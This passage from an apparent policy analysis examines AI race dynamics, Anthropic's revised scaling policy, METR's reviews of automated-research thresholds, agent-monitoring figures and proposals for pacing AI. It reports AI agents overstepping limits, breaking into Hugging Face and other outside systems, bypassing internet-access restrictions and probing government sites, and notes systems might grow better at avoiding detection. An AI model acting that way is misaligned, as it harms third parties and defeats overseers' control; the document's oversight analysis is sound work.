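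But a leader's caution may not make the follower more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simple race game were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier actions.

Taking humans out of the loop early can be a sensible choice for a developer in a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which a company advances 1 step in each safe round and 1.5 in each unsafe one. Only a company that wins or ties for first place risks a setback, so a company that is behind faces that risk only if unsafe development helps it win or tie. In the running example, removing the person gives a similar gain in speed at the third or fourth insight.

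Even a developer that is ahead has reason to hurry unless its lead is secure. In Gan's model, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has only a 55% chance of winning the prize. Gaining another month would raise that chance by almost two percentage points, slightly more than gaining a month would if all three labs were level.

Armstrong and colleagues reach the more hopeful result because, in their model, a developer with a large enough lead is certain to win. That assumption may be more realistic once one developer's AI systems are rapidly pulling ahead of everyone else's. But the developer would have to know how far ahead it was, and its rivals have good reason to keep their best systems secret.

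## Have developers kept humans in the loop under competition?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training when it wrote version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks that it first published in 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which was to stop training more powerful models for a time if the necessary safety procedures couldn't keep up. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, such pauses no longer apply if the company believes it doesn't lead its competitors.

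Anthropic gave competition as a reason for easing its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reported in *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

The new rule resembles one that Armstrong and colleagues derived, in which a leading team takes more safety precautions the larger its lead, and none if it has no lead. But in their model the leader knows how large its lead is, whereas Anthropic has to guess. If two companies are about level, each can honestly believe it is behind, and then neither pauses.

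The change was smaller than some headlines implied. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing safeguards. The company also began publishing Risk Reports and a list of non-binding safety goals, and it promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. That promise could raise standards where better safeguards add little burden, but it wouldn't protect a month of human review in a close race, because a month's delay would itself be a large burden.

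People also disagree about how firm the old pledge was. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the new version, Anthropic was responsible for making it easy to get the impression that it was committing to pause unilaterally. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had more than a dozen times described the policy as binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. The pledge's removal suggests that a voluntary promise to accept delay may not survive competition. It doesn't show that Anthropic took anyone out of the loop, because the pledge never covered the review of individual insights.

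### A threshold too close to call

Anthropic has also set an early-warning threshold for automated research, the point where AI speeds up the work enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Rodriguez explains, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development.

In its public report in August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator.

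METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that the line for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands in relation to its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

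The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimates. A company that waits until it is sure the factor exceeds two could therefore act long after the factor has passed two. Acting once the company can no longer rule out a factor of two would be safer, and on METR's reading that was already the case in July.

Anthropic can also change its threshold for automated research. The contents page of its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold among the changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading company to adjust a threshold that a model crosses in a seemingly harmless way, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't. If he is right, the threshold serves more as a prompt for the company to use its judgement than as a rule.

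METR agreed with Anthropic's February Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had had no other information.

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's researchers still control the process. But rivals who have to rely on a company's public statements could easily misjudge how automated its research is.

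Anthropic's monitoring figures give some idea of how much of its AI agents' work people see. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. Anthropic analysed over a billion decisions that month, so human reviewers received roughly one case for every 4.5 million decisions.

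This may be a sensible way to monitor agents whose actions are mostly harmless, and the Risk Report also lists code reviews among the checks that can block their work. But the human part of this monitoring adds almost nothing to the time per insight, because software does the checking that research has to wait for and people look at a few cases later.

### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence of restraint comes from the months after July 2026, when several incidents came to light in which AI agents had acted outside their assigned tasks. In the most serious one, described in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 1*, OpenAI left an internal model unsupervised for a week during a security evaluation, and its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later deactivated the model permanently.

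On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during evaluations, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

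OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. This time it paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

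A single two-week pause moves the singularity in the running example from month 24 to month 24.5 and changes nothing else. The September pause could do more because it interrupted the research that AI does as well as the training of better AI. Without tools, the models can't run experiments or write code into a working system. According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), OpenAI also said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the work waits for a human decision while that condition holds.

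Shelving a release is different, since the company can still use the model for its own research. The same is true when a government delays a release. In June, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet and approved access customer by customer. Hashim called this the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime for the most advanced models, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Such a regime can protect the public from a finished model without slowing research inside the company.

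### Does oversight pay, or only return after a failure?

Suppose daily human checks on the OpenAI evaluation would have taken a day of research time in total. OpenAI lost at least two weeks of one kind of training to the incident, so the checks would have saved time overall if more than one evaluation in 14 would have led to such an incident without them. Nobody outside the company knows the real rate. The public also doesn't hear about developers that skipped the same checks and had no incident.

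The order of events suggests that companies mostly restored oversight after a failure. OpenAI tightened its controls after July, but an agent still got past them in September. Anthropic's pause also followed incidents. These companies did accept delays in the middle of a race, which is more than the simplest version of the race argument implies, but they did so after the danger was visible and public.

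Pausing only after incidents would do little to slow the loop. If one insight in ten led to an incident and a month's pause, the pauses would add an average of three days per insight. There would be no singularity, because the pauses would never stop, but a thousandfold rise in AI working speed would come at month 25 instead of month 24. If each insight also made incidents a few per cent rarer, the pauses would add up to a finite time and the singularity would return. This would happen whether incidents became rarer because the systems were safer or because they were better at avoiding detection.

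Meta may be an exception to this pattern. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that it had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without asking rivals to do the same, as The Indian Express reported in *The AI safety debate*. He cited the delay as evidence that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. It shows that a company can sometimes slow down alone, but postponing one product hurts a company much less than falling behind in research.

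### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Many people inside the companies didn't think those incentives were enough. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for ways to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

Dario Amodei signed the letter, and on 12 September he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He pointed to early signs of recursive self-improvement and to the incidents with agents. He asked companies to slow down rather than stop, improving their models at a pace that lets alignment, monitoring and security catch up. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk. In the running example,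 that would be enough time to spend a month reviewing each of 12 to 24 insights.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with Amodei. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms may be willing to slow down together even when none would do so alone. But endorsing a slower pace is easy, and the companies had not yet done the harder parts of the plan.

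Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). That step also takes a developer the least time. Amodei wanted antitrust waivers for the second step, because antitrust law might otherwise prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new laws to start building confidence in their safety, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

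METR's assessment of Anthropic continued until late October and found rapid acceleration. Amodei may still have meant what he wrote, because he had asked the industry to slow down together, and Anthropic hadn't promised to slow down alone. Six weeks was also very little time for an agreement to take effect.

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed with the call. Trump has dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax". Some executives and investors suspected the largest companies of wanting rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported deliberate pacing but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies.

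Trump's opposition is probably the biggest obstacle to the plan. An antitrust waiver needs the government's support, and so does any limit on companies that don't want to slow down.

Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November, after METR's report, Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security have improved a lot.

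### Which proposals would add human time?

Ord mentions the first three proposals in the table. An entry of "none" in the second column means that research wouldn't have to wait.

| Proposal | Time added to each step | Does it bind all rivals? | Can outsiders verify it? | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting generation times | None | Only if every relevant government requires it | Yes, from training records | Filing a report |
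| Limit on monthly capability gains | Sets a minimum time per gain | Only if every relevant government enforces it | Partly, because scores are noisy | None needed |
| Compulsory pauses | The length of each pause | Only if every relevant government enforces them | Partly, if inspectors have access | Real if people decide when to resume |
| Embedded evaluators | None | No | They do the verifying | Real scrutiny, but no power to approve |
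| Safety cases before large training runs | Time to write and judge each case | Only if every relevant government requires them | Easily for existence, less so for quality | Real if a reader can say no |
| White House accord | None | No | Depends on the auditors | Depends on the auditors |
| US–China dialogue | None | No | No agreed way yet | Talks between officials |

A limit on monthly capability gains could remove the singularity without keeping anyone in the loop, because AI systems could do all the work and pause until the next month whenever they reached the limit. It could also leave room for rapid growth. On the figures used by Cunningham and colleagues, each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a cap of 1.5 points a month would still allow four doublings a year, or sixteenfold growth in effective compute. Enforcement would also be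 awkward, because capability jumps when a training run finishes and a regulator would need test scores for unreleased models.

The number of compulsory pauses matters more than their length. Three pauses of three months each would delay the singularity in the running example from month 24 to month 33. A three-month pause after every tenfold rise in AI working speed would prevent the singularity, because there would always be another pause before it. Either rule would have to cover research done by AI systems, as OpenAI's September pause did. Otherwise the AI systems could spend each pause collecting insights to use as soon as it ended.

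Anthropic already has six embedded evaluators from METR, who have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, although Anthropic can remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. Earlier reviewers had less freedom. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't do so or redact anything.

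METR can now say what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks. Unlike those regulators, though, METR can only publish and can't order the company to change what it does.

Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that six people can't audit a leading AI company. With 30,000 agents at work, there are 5,000 for each evaluator. He is right about a full audit, but a small team could use the company's records to measure how long finished AI work waits for a person to review it, and how often that person changes or rejects it. Publishing those numbers would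 help outsiders tell whether reviewers are checking the work or just approving it. If several companies published them, each would have less reason to skip reviews out of fear that its competitors already were.

Outside review can also come too late to control anything. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models sixteen weeks after the date the verdict covered, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more models. If every insight in the running example had to wait sixteen weeks for such a verdict, a thousandfold rise in AI working speed would take about five years instead of two. Developers in a race would strongly resist that delay, but a review doesn't slow the loop unless they have to wait for it.

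A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's Risk Reports come close. The August report bases its assessment of misalignment on eight numbered claims, but it covers models that already exist. If developers had to submit a safety case before each large training run, and an independent reader could reject it, every generation of models would depend on a human decision.

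That step could shrink as AI took over the writing and the judging. The August report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. If people came to rely on such reviews and merely signed off on them, the requirement would formally remain but would hardly slow anything down.

The White House accord has the weakest claim to control the pace. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nvidia's Huang and Meta's Zuckerberg signed after rejecting an industry-wide slowdown, so they evidently didn't regard the accord as a promise to slow down. Its main value may be that it extends outside auditing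 beyond the two companies that had already promised it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the accord alongside the company's own commitment.

None of these measures would bind Chinese developers unless China adopted something similar. On 25 September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither limits what developers can do. Sharing generation times, the number of months between one model and the next, might be a good first step for the two governments, because it would show how fast the loop is running without revealing much about how to build the models.
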